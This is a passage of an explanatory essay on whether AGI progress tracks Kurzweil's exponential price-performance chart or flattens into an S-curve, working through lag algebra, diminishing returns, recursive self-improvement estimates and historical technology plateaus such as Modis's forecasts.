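# Does Progress Toward AGI Follow the Exponential Technology Curve or a Flattening S-Curve?

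## The growth chart and the claim that AI bends it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody has settled the exact threshold, and forecasts of when machines will reach it differ by decades. Some of the best-known forecasts of an early date rely on a single chart, which shows how much computing a dollar has bought since the 1890s. That amount has grown by a roughly steady factor each decade, even through the Depression and two world wars. Futurists who present the chart to business and policy audiences tend to extend the line to the point where a cheap computer matches a human brain, and to predict human-level AI at or near that point.

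One objection is that AI lags behind the hardware it runs on, so a chart that also included AI would bend into an S-curve over the next several years, with fast growth slowing and then reaching a plateau. The hardware record itself is not in dispute. To judge the objection, we first need to know what the chart measures.

### What the chart plots

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made the chart famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he calculated how many instructions per second each of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers delivered for $1,000, in constant dollars. The chart plots the results by year on a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor. A straight line on such an axis means a constant rate of growth, as Our World in Data points out in its account of Moore's law.

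*Accelerating Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) divides the machines into five kinds, in order: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers and integrated circuits. The 1890 US Census used electromechanical calculators, and CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil prefers speed per dollar to transistor counts because it reflects every kind of improvement, from finer circuits to better processor design, and because it can be used to compare a relay with a microchip.

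The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept the chart current on his site. His 2016 version, in steve.blog's *Moore’s Law over 120 Years*, added seven points, all of them Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), whose many parallel units suit neural networks. After a reader noticed that some dots sat about four years too far left, Jurvetson found that he had stretched the graph unevenly while enlarging a slide, and he redrew it. By the time of steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), the frontier had moved to Tesla's Dojo and to chips designed solely for neural networks.

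The 2024 edition on steve.blog shows a 10^21-fold improvement over 128 years, with each tick marking a factor of 100. That is about seventy doublings, or one every 22 months on average. Jurvetson plots only the record-setting machines and leaves out thousands below the line, so the chart shows the best available rather than the typical purchase. The dot at the top right also calls for caution because it is a prediction for 2026, for a chip from the company Mythic. Jurvetson advises planning on another twenty years of the same trend.

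### Why Kurzweil expects the line to continue

Kurzweil explains the trend with his law of accelerating returns, the idea that each generation of a technology supplies better tools for making the next. His mathematical model uses two quantities, computing power per unit cost (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C1·W, and that computing adds to knowledge at a rate proportional to its power, dW/dt = C2·V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, which means that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, and therefore exponentially.

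Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. The formula in his essay has an exponent that increases with the square of time, although solving his equation gives an exponent that increases exponentially. Both curve upward on a logarithmic chart. In 2001 he thought the data had this shape. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

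The later data look straighter. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the record from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line. In a Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the endpoints at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine. That is an increase of about 19 quadrillion times (he said 75 quadrillion on air), or a doubling roughly every year and a half. At that price, $1,000 buys around 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, about a hundredth of what the 2001 essay projected for 2023. The comparison is a little unfair, since the essay assumed specialised neural-network circuits that Kurzweil expected to be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation. Even so, the later data fit a steady exponential better than one that bends upward.

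This theory already includes S-curves. Kurzweil holds that any one method of computing improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then reaches its limits, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest. On his account, growth continues because a new method takes over, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be next. Jurvetson likewise wrote on steve.blog that general computing power continues to grow across a series of S-curves. A critic of the chart therefore has to argue that no successor will arrive in time, because one technology levelling off is consistent with the theory.

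### From the line to human-level AI

At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Kurzweil said that he had projected the curve from 1980 out to 2050, and that 36 years later it was exactly where it should be. To predict AI from that curve, he needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. In the 2024 interview he put the requirement at "about a trillion calculations per second", which he had expected in 2029.

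If the trillion is per dollar, as the chart's axis suggests, the bar is now a twentieth of what it was in 2001. A factor of twenty is a little over four doublings, so at the average pace this moves the date by only six to seven years. Kurzweil himself argues that large errors about the brain shift his dates only slightly. That makes his estimate robust, but only as a date for hardware.

Kurzweil called brain-sized hardware a necessary but not sufficient condition for human-level ability. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, with robots the size of blood cells scanning it by 2030. He also expected computers to learn by reading, which is closer to how today's language models came about. Neither route appears on the chart. Even so, the economist John Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), treats Moore's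 law as the key to the claim about AI.

Kurzweil therefore predicts AGI in 2029, along with a machine that passes the Turing test. A machine passes if judges who exchange text messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. He predicts the Singularity in 2045, when people will connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence millions of times. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says he treats the law of accelerating returns as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. The chart alone cannot prove that, because the argument also requires the software to be ready in time.

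### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over equal periods. The formula is y = A·e^(gt), where A is the starting value, g is the growth rate and t is time. The doubling time is constant at 0.693/g.

A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, follows y = K/(1+e^(−r(t−t0))), where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t0 is the midpoint, when y equals half of K. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) uses the usual example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply while nearly everyone can still be infected, then slow as the disease runs out of people to infect. The proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K). It falls from the beginning, though for a long time the decline is too small to notice.

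Superexponential growth has a doubling time that shrinks. Kurzweil's 2001 curve is one case.

The table gives an example of each. The exponential doubles every period. The logistic curve, with a ceiling of 1,024 and a midpoint at t = 10, starts at almost the same value and growth rate. The superexponential, y = 2^(t + t²/40), also starts at the exponential's growth rate, but its doubling time has halved by t = 20. The plain values are heights on a linear axis, and the log₁₀ values are heights on a logarithmic one.

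| t | Exponential | log₁₀ | Logistic | log₁₀ | Superexponential | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 | 16 | 1.20 | 21 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.41 | 205 | 2.31 | 776 | 2.89 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.61 | 819 | 2.91 | 49,667 | 4.70 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4.82 | 1,008 | 3.00 | 5.5 million | 6.74 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6.02 | 1,023 | 3.01 | 1.07 billion | 9.03 |

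On the logarithmic axis, the exponential is a straight line because it rises by the same 1.20 in every row. The superexponential rises by more each time. The logistic curve starts out straight and then flattens. It forms an S only on the linear axis, where it gains about 15, then 189, 614, 189 and 15.

On a linear axis, a logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so progress looks fastest there even though the proportional growth rate has already fallen by half. The logistic value at that point is exactly half of what the exponential formula predicts. Each tick on Jurvetson's axis marks a hundredfold increase, so a factor of two is about a seventh of one tick. A series could reach its midpoint on such a chart with hardly any visible bend.

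### The objection, premise by premise

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. The chart measures hardware.
2. The people looking at it care about AI.
3. AI lags hardware.
4. So a chart that includes AI flattens over the next several years.

Readers can check premise 1 by looking at the chart's axis. Kurzweil's measure rises with clever processor design as well as with smaller transistors, but it doesn't show what a machine could do with its calculations.

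The evidence for premise 2 is how presenters use the chart. Jurvetson recommends it because customers value computation per dollar, then adds that the trend predicts "mind-bending AI futures". For an audience interested in those futures, computation per dollar is a proxy for AI progress.

Premise 3 is ambiguous. It could mean that AI ability follows hardware by a fixed number of years and grows just as fast, which is a constant lag, or that it grows more slowly, so the gap widens. Testing the premise requires measurements of both AI ability and hardware over time. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related claim about rates. It describes AI progress as slow and incremental and denies that it is a fast exponential outpacing Moore's law. Someone could accept either this claim or a constant lag and reject the other.

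The conclusion in step 4 mixes algebra with forecasting. Algebra can settle what a lagging series does to a curve, but only data can show whether AI progress is about to flatten. The relevant data are test scores, the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, comparisons with computing power, AI companies' internal records, and projections of how much more money and electricity will be available.

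### Whether growth ends, whether it is slowing, and where it stops

Nobody in this dispute claims that growth can go on for ever. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit intelligence, though he places that limit a couple of centuries away. He answers the usual comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short, by arguing that technology draws on resources that are harder to exhaust, namely human ingenuity and the better tools each generation produces. Astral Codex Ten concedes that every exponential eventually flattens, but denies that this gives any information about when. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) asks how many doublings remain before growth reaches some limit, perhaps the supply of power and water for data centres.

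Researchers disagree about whether AI progress is slowing. METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, reports that this length has grown exponentially since 2019. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and puts the inflection point in the past.

Even a correct answer to that question would not show whether AI will level off before AGI, because that depends on how high the ceiling is. If AGI corresponds to a value of 700 on the logistic curve in the table, an observer at t = 10 can correctly say that growth has passed its inflection point, yet the curve still reaches AGI about one period later. If AGI corresponds to 1,100, the curve never reaches it, even though early growth looked exponential, because 1,100 is above the ceiling.

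So the definition of AGI determines how high the curve has to rise. In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil described AGI as a computer that can do "anything a human can do". A system that surpasses people at nearly everything but stalls at one task would never meet that definition, though it would have qualified long before if AGI meant doing most cognitive work. Kurzweil also uses the Turing test, which is no more precise because Turing never specified how to run it. Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, who have a bet on the outcome, had to write their own rules, which Kurzweil considers much harder than other versions.

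People also change their definitions after seeing results. Kurzweil gives the example of Tomaso Poggio, an MIT specialist in AI and cognitive science, who said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do and was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. Poggio then questioned whether the ability amounted to true intelligence. Unless AGI is defined in advance, anyone who predicts a plateau short of it can raise the standard in the same way, and anyone who predicts AGI by 2029 can just as easily lower it.

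## What adding a lagging AI series does to the curve

A series that trails an exponential by a fixed number of years is also exponential, so step 4 of the objection does not follow from premise 3. A few lines of algebra show why, and what else would have to be true for a chart that includes AI to flatten.

### Constant and widening lags

Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every d years, so hardware follows H(t) = H₀·2^(t/d). If AI ability lags hardware by L years, then A(t) = H(t − L), which equals H(t) divided by the constant 2^(L/d). With a ten-year lag and a two-year doubling time, that constant is 2⁵, or 32, so AI is 32 times lower than hardware in every year. On a logarithmic chart the two lines are parallel, with AI's ten years to the right. The vertical gap is about three-quarters of a tick on Jurvetson's axis.

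An AI series that follows hardware at a constant lag repeats any bend in the hardware line. If hardware had levelled off in 2020, an AI series ten years behind would level off in 2030. The hardware record has no plateau, so the lagged series would not have one either.

The lag could also widen. If hardware doubles every two years and AI every four, and both start at 1, then after 20 years hardware reaches 1,024 and AI reaches 32, the level hardware reached in year 10. AI then trails by ten years, and after 40 years it trails by twenty. On a logarithmic chart, AI's line is straight but half as steep as hardware's. A chart that plotted hardware up to the present and AI from then on would show a kink, because a tenfold increase would take about 13 years instead of less than seven. An AI system 1,000 times better than today's would arrive in about 40 years instead of 20. This delay would make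 a 2029 forecast less plausible, but AI's growth would still have no ceiling.

Adding the AI series to the hardware series doesn't produce an S-curve. With a constant lag of ten years, the sum is always 33/32 of hardware, so it grows at the same rate as hardware. With a widening lag, hardware makes up a growing share of the total, so the combined line gets slightly steeper over time.

### How a plateau can come from the drawing

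A chart can flatten while everything on it keeps growing if the line gradually changes what it measures. For example, an index might start as pure hardware and end as pure AI, with AI's weight w rising evenly from 0 to 1 over T years. If the index is a geometric average, its height on a logarithmic axis is the weighted average of the heights of the two lines. If hardware grows at rate g and AI follows the same path L years later, the logarithm of the index, measured from the start of the shift, is gt − w·gL. During the shift w = t/T, so this becomes g(1 − L/T)·t. The index therefore grows at rate g(1 − L/T) during the shift and at rate g before and after it. If the lag and the shift both last ten years, the growth rate during the shift is zero.

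The table works through that case with a two-year doubling time. It is this report's own calculation and doesn't describe any published index.

| Year | Hardware | AI (10 years behind) | Weight on AI | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16 | 0.5 | 0% | 16 |
| 0 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 32 |
| 1 | 45 | 1.4 | 10% | 32 |
| 2 | 64 | 2 | 20% | 32 |
| 3 | 91 | 2.8 | 30% | 32 |
| 4 | 128 | 4 | 40% | 32 |
| 5 | 181 | 5.7 | 50% | 32 |
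| 6 | 256 | 8 | 60% | 32 |
| 7 | 362 | 11 | 70% | 32 |
| 8 | 512 | 16 | 80% | 32 |
| 9 | 724 | 23 | 90% | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 100% | 32 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 64 | 100% | 64 |
| 14 | 4,096 | 128 | 100% | 128 |

Between year 0 and year 10, hardware and AI each improve 32-fold, but the index doesn't move. Someone looking at the index in year 8 would see a long exponential ending in a plateau and might well fit an S-curve to it, even though the old growth rate returns two years later.

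Changing the lag or the averaging method changes the shape of the index. With a five-year lag and a ten-year shift, the index grows at half speed. With a fifteen-year lag, it falls for a decade. An ordinary arithmetic average, using the same numbers as in the table, climbs to about 117 in year 7 and then drops back to 32 by year 10. Hardware and AI progress are unchanged from the table, so this difference comes entirely from the averaging.

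A person can make the same mistake without computing an index, by reading the left side of Kurzweil's chart as hardware and the right side as AI.

### Diminishing returns

A more serious argument for flattening concerns how much ability a model gains from more computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule of thumb, each equal step in ability takes a constant multiple of the resources, such as ten times as much.

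In symbols, ability is S = a·log C, where C is compute. If compute grows exponentially, C = C₀·e^(ct), then S = a·log C₀ + a·c·t, which is a straight line on an ordinary axis. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level, contrasts this case with one where new capabilities grow in proportion to compute and therefore exponentially. The report treats either case, or anything in between, as possible.

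They estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows about tenfold a year. Suppose ability is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute. Ability then rises one point a year, or ten points over a decade, while effective compute grows ten-billion-fold. Now suppose that each point doubles the value of the work a model can do. Value then grows exponentially, doubling every year and rising 1,024-fold over the decade, even though ability grows linearly.

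If the growth rate of compute halves, so that a tenfold increase takes two years, ability gains five points over the decade and value rises 32-fold. Both slopes halve, but neither levels off. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the same proportion to METR's measure of task length by dividing past growth in task length by past growth in compute, then multiplying the result by future growth in compute.

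The tenfold estimate is the rounded product of three annual factors, which are 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from better algorithms (11.25 before rounding). If investment stopped growing, the other two would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, and under logarithmic returns ability would rise at about 62% of its former speed. If algorithms stopped improving too, the speed would fall to about a sixth. Gains that now take one year would then take six, and most people would probably call that a plateau even though no ceiling exists. The 62% may be too high, since it assumes that algorithms improve regardless of spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

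Logarithmic returns can also make a chart misleading when AI and hardware share an axis. Ability that rises from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 points over three decades gains 10 points each decade. On a logarithmic axis the steps are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, so the line bends towards the horizontal while the hardware line stays straight. Of the cases the algebra covers, this one comes closest to supporting the objection, but the line still rises, and plotting the value of the work instead would straighten it.

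Chess shows how much the shape of the curve depends on the choice of measure. In a 2018 post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the best programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. Ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The center asked whether designing better machines might show the same diminishing returns. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would increase over time like T·log T, barely faster than a straight line, without an intelligence explosion.

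The post calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is the logarithm of a strength score, and that the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. So the programs that improved linearly in Elo improved exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. Ord sees little agreement about which kind of scale is more natural for AI.

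Long tasks behave in a similar way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) models a task as a chain of steps, each with the same independent chance of success. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. At 99.5% accuracy that rises to about 138 steps, and at 99.75% to about 277. The second gain in accuracy is half the first, but each gain doubles the length. Accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%, but the length can keep growing exponentially. Real tasks don't fit this model exactly, because a system may catch its own mistake, or one mistake may cause several more.

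### What could cause a real ceiling

For growth to stop, some opposing effect must strengthen as AI improves. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes the logistic curve as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which is exponential growth minus a second term. The second term is tiny compared with the first while ability A is far below the ceiling K, and the two cancel when A reaches K. Anyone who predicts a plateau needs to identify what the second term represents in the real world and give some reason to think it is already large.

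Limited resources could slow progress. Larger training runs need more money, chips, energy and data-centre sites, and the supply of good text grows slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Current methods may also reach their limits. Ord suggests that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that even the best possible neural network may use computing power far less effectively than the best possible method would.

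Genewein and colleagues add a hypothetical limit, the abstraction barrier, that could fall near human level. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained on an equally large body of text from before Newton, they argue, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and any theory of gravity. If AI can't form new concepts from raw observation, its progress may slow to the pace of physical experiments.

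Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries are used up. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes a little over a year before the same money can run 18 times as many of them. This covers only the thinking, though, and somebody still has to run the experiments, some of which can't go any faster.

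Genewein and colleagues also pair every other bottleneck with a possible answer. Models might generate their own training data, and income from AI might pay for more chips. Governments might deliberately slow development, though competition between countries works against that. No one yet knows how to test general ability above human level, and without good feedback any process of self-improvement could stall. They don't claim to know which of these bottlenecks would halt progress and which would only slow it.

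None of this shows how high the ceiling is. Ord's list ranges from the limits of intelligence itself, which even a perfect reasoner would face, to flaws in whichever AI starts the process. The limits of intelligence would leave room for AI far beyond human ability, while flaws in the starting AI could stop progress at almost any point. The DeepMind list also concerns the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Some of its items, such as data and money, also apply earlier, but a bottleneck that stops AI from greatly surpassing people is not evidence that AI will fail to match them.

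### AI that improves AI

The case for acceleration uses the same kind of equation with a different exponent. In dA/dt = k·A^p, A's rate of improvement depends on its current level. Progress is linear if p is 0, quadratic if p is ½, and exponential if p is 1. If p is above 1, progress is superexponential, and the curve, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this literally. The claim is that such a curve could fit a large part of AI's rise before something else takes over.

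AI doing AI research might push the exponent above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways that progress feeds back into AI research. More capable systems can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient ones supply more research labour from the same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, measure the strength of the feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, including the help that better AI gives to researchers. If that percentage is below 1%, growth slows unless people add more labour or computing power from outside. At exactly 1% growth is exponential, and above 1% it speeds up by itself. Even when growth slows, it has no ceiling, because the equation lacks the second term of the S-curve.

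They then try to work out where AI stands. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combined from many benchmarks, one extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They put the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9%, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers. On that estimate, the feedback is too weak at present, although they see signs that it is getting stronger.

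Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. The threshold between fading and accelerating progress is again 1, here for the return to research effort. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This is compatible with the 9%, which concerns the partial help AI gives now. The tenfold rise assumes full automation, which is much further from anything observed so far.

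The biggest doubt about the second calculation concerns computing power for experiments. If testing an idea takes proportionally more compute as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, which would ease the problem, but Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as unsettled.

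Even a loop that accelerates may run only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that relies on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, cutting the improvable one's use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and then the gains stop until somebody improves the other. Gains also stop when there is little room left for improvement. Code that already runs a chip at 50% of its capacity can at best become twice as fast. In both cases, a burst of growth ends in a plateau, so AI-driven research can itself produce an S-curve.

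Ord reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the generation time, his term for how long one round of the loop takes. He recounts an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Since they run on those computers, their next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite within four years. This happens only because the generation time shrinks to zero. Training a large model can now take three months or more, and new chip-making methods can take decades. If the generation time has a minimum and each round brings the same percentage gain, growth settles into a faster exponential instead of reaching infinity.

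This is why Ord considers it quite plausible that progress is exponential while people do the research, becomes superexponential as AI shortens the loop, returns to exponential growth at a higher speed, and finally levels off. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to turn runaway growth into an S-shape, though they say nobody knows at what point. Progress could therefore accelerate and still level off eventually, so good evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

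### "Exponential AI takeoff is a myth"

Critics often go from arguing that AI growth has a ceiling to the much stronger claim that it will slow soon and near human level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, bases this claim on five limits. Moore's law is slowing. Algorithms give their largest gains early, as sorting methods did in the 1950s. Models have already used much of the best text. New knowledge requires slow experiments in the real world, because a simulation contains only what its builders already know. Finally, the world is too chaotic to predict, so extra intelligence would bring less and less power. The author expects AI to level off at roughly the ability of a brilliant person who remembers everything humanity knows.

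Exponential growth continues only while no constraint limits it, so a single constraint, perhaps one that nobody has thought of, is enough to cause a plateau.

In the comments, readers argued that more efficient algorithms must be possible because people learn from far less data than language models do. One commenter agreed that growth would end in an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level, since human brains are limited by neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second and by having to fit through the birth canal. Another pointed to stacked chips, new materials and faster memory, and thought the evidence about limits to knowledge was too weak to rule anything out.

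The author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the five, but defended it on two grounds. Convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, date from the 1980s, so it would be surprising if researchers had missed a huge improvement for 40 years. And the brain may look efficient only because evolution trained it in advance. The author also argued that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can extract more from a dataset than it contains.

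That last answer is the strongest part of the post, but its timing now looks too early. The post cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out the following year, whereas Genewein and colleagues put the date later this decade. Also, a single constraint can stop progress only if nothing can replace the scarce input. If other inputs can substitute for it, losing it reduces the slope, as in the earlier arithmetic with investment and algorithms.

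Whether data holds back progress seems to vary by field. In mathematics and coding, a model can attempt a problem, check the result automatically and learn from its successes, so it needs fewer human examples. The post accepts that this works in chess and Go, where the simulation includes everything that matters. Chan and colleagues contrast such fields with biology, where real-world feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive. Ord also thinks performance may level off where no automatic check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

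## How past technologies grew, and milestone charts that include AI

Past technologies have followed every shape of growth described so far. Some levelled off, others kept improving for decades because new methods replaced old ones, and a few kept growing after forecasts that they were about to stall. Futurists have also tried to chart the pace of change as a whole by plotting turning points such as writing, the steam engine and the internet. Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded the forecasting firm Growth Dynamics, has published such a chart with AI as the latest turning point. It peaks at about the present, which makes it the closest published version of the objection.

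### Exponentials made of S-curves

Suppose each technology raises performance tenfold over ten years and then stalls, just as a successor takes over. After 50 years, performance has risen 100,000-fold, the same as steady growth of 26% a year, even though every technology has levelled off.

The overall trend stays exponential only if each successor arrives on time and brings the same proportional gain. If one arrives 20 years late, the trend flattens for 20 years before growth resumes. If each gain is half the previous one on a logarithmic scale (tenfold, then 3.2-fold, then 1.8-fold, and so on), the total gain never exceeds 100-fold.

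Many technologies have followed exponential trends for long periods. Bela Nagy's performance curve database, which Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* describes as perhaps the most systematic attempt at extrapolating such trends, contains many examples. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so we can't tell from the number of such trends how many are S-curves in their early stages.

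In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) agrees that long growth comes in steps, but argues that the steps together form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the phases together fit a single S-curve. In his model, the steps last longest around the middle of the large curve and get shorter as the curve nears its ceiling. If a technology's product names change three times as often as they used to, that would therefore suggest the technology is about 87% exhausted.

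Modis applied this method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 was on track for 53%. He concluded that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. Microsoft then left Windows 10 without a successor from July 2015 to October 2021, longer than XP had lasted. His model rules out a record life cycle so late on the curve, so the shrinking intervals were a poor guide to the ceiling.

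### Growth that stopped

Sometimes a technology reaches its limit and no better one follows. Astral Codex Ten recounts how the airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. The last of them, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and neither governments nor companies have had enough reason to develop anything faster.

Airliner speeds levelled off well below any physical limit. The computer scientist James Carroll (2014) points out in *What is the Pace of Technological Change?* that the Wright brothers flew at about 7 miles an hour in 1903 and that a Boeing 707 flew at about 570 half a century later. After another half-century, Boeing's far more complex 787 was no faster. Supersonic airliners existed but lost money, so a ceiling can come from what people are willing to pay for. Modis expects the same of computing because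 he thinks people will eventually stop wanting more of it, as they stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators.

Computing has already had one such stop. In 2005 Kurzweil projected that the clock speed of microprocessors, the number of cycles they run per second, would keep rising exponentially. Engineers were then finding that faster clocks overheated the chips, and clock speeds levelled off. The fastest supercomputers kept improving at the same exponential rate because designers added more processor cores and more machines. Whether growth stopped therefore depends on what one measures. Programs that could be split into thousands of parallel pieces kept getting faster after those that had to run one step at a time hit a plateau.

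Carroll is less sure about gene sequencing, whose price fell faster than Moore's law for years and then stalled. Around the time it stalled, customers began sending samples to large commercial laboratories, and demand rose steeply. He suspects that the laboratories' costs kept falling while demand kept the price up, but they keep their costs secret.

Growth can also stay close to exponential for generations before it slows. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to cumulative US oil production and found that they described the data equally well from 1859 to 1951. The curves diverged only when cumulative production had reached about 20% of the S-curve's ceiling.

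Modis's best forecast concerns AIDS. In the late 1980s some people feared for the survival of the species, but the S-curve he fitted to data up to 1988 levelled off with AIDS deaths at 2.3% of all US deaths. Later figures followed the curve, and the share stopped rising by 1995, a plateau that most forecasters missed. Modis attributes it to collective self-control in American society, though the curve was accurate whatever the cause.

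### Forecasts that flattened too early

Official forecasters have also predicted plateaus that did not happen. Year after year, the International Energy Agency projected in its World Energy Outlook that additions of solar power would level off, but Astral Codex Ten reports that deployment kept growing at the same rate. For countries with falling birth rates, the UN's population forecasters repeatedly projected that the decline would ease, but it continued. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in the past year, but Colombia's and Chile's have not.

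In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend must end but wrong about when. These examples don't show how often such forecasts fail, though, because they come from an Astral Codex Ten list of notorious mistakes. A fair count would also include successes like the AIDS curve.

Modis has made the same kind of error. By 2012 he considered the internet boom over for the time being. He thought internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and put the ceiling in the European Union at about 67%. More than 90% of people in both places now use the internet. He was more careful about the rest of the world, where he expected use to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years and then, after a pause to build infrastructure, to climb much further.

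An S-curve's ceiling is the hardest part to estimate from early data. In a simulation study with Alain Debecker, Modis found that a ceiling estimated from only the start of the curve can be off by up to 75% in either direction, at a 90% confidence level. That range assumes the data follow a single S-curve. If they don't, estimates can differ by much more, as his own population forecasts show. When he fitted world population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, fits only the data since 1950 and gets about 9 billion in 2040, with growth slowing. The earlier figure is almost 200 times larger. He reconciles the two by suggesting that further S-curves could follow the present one, but then growth would not end at the first plateau.

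Modis nevertheless offers a rule for how much growth remains. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, and he takes this as the point where nobody could confuse the two. From there the quantity can grow about sevenfold. In his three examples (oil, transistor counts and population), growth began to seriously affect society at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, so he concludes that a trend can grow at most 14-fold once it starts to matter.

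If that rule applied to AI, which plainly matters already, the ceiling would be close. But three examples are weak evidence for a general law, and for transistor counts Modis set the ceiling himself by requiring the curve to flatten by the late 2020s. The rule is also hard to use in practice, because before a curve bends, an observer can't tell whether it has reached 13% of its ceiling or 0.1%.

### Kurzweil's milestone charts

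Besides plotting the price of computing, Kurzweil argues for acceleration from much older history. He lists events that changed the world, beginning with the formation of the Milky Way, and plots the time between each event and the next. The intervals shrink from billions of years to decades and follow a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. As Carroll describes, Kurzweil repeated the exercise with several other people's lists, then with all of them combined, and found the same trend each time. If the trend continued, world-changing events would eventually happen every second.

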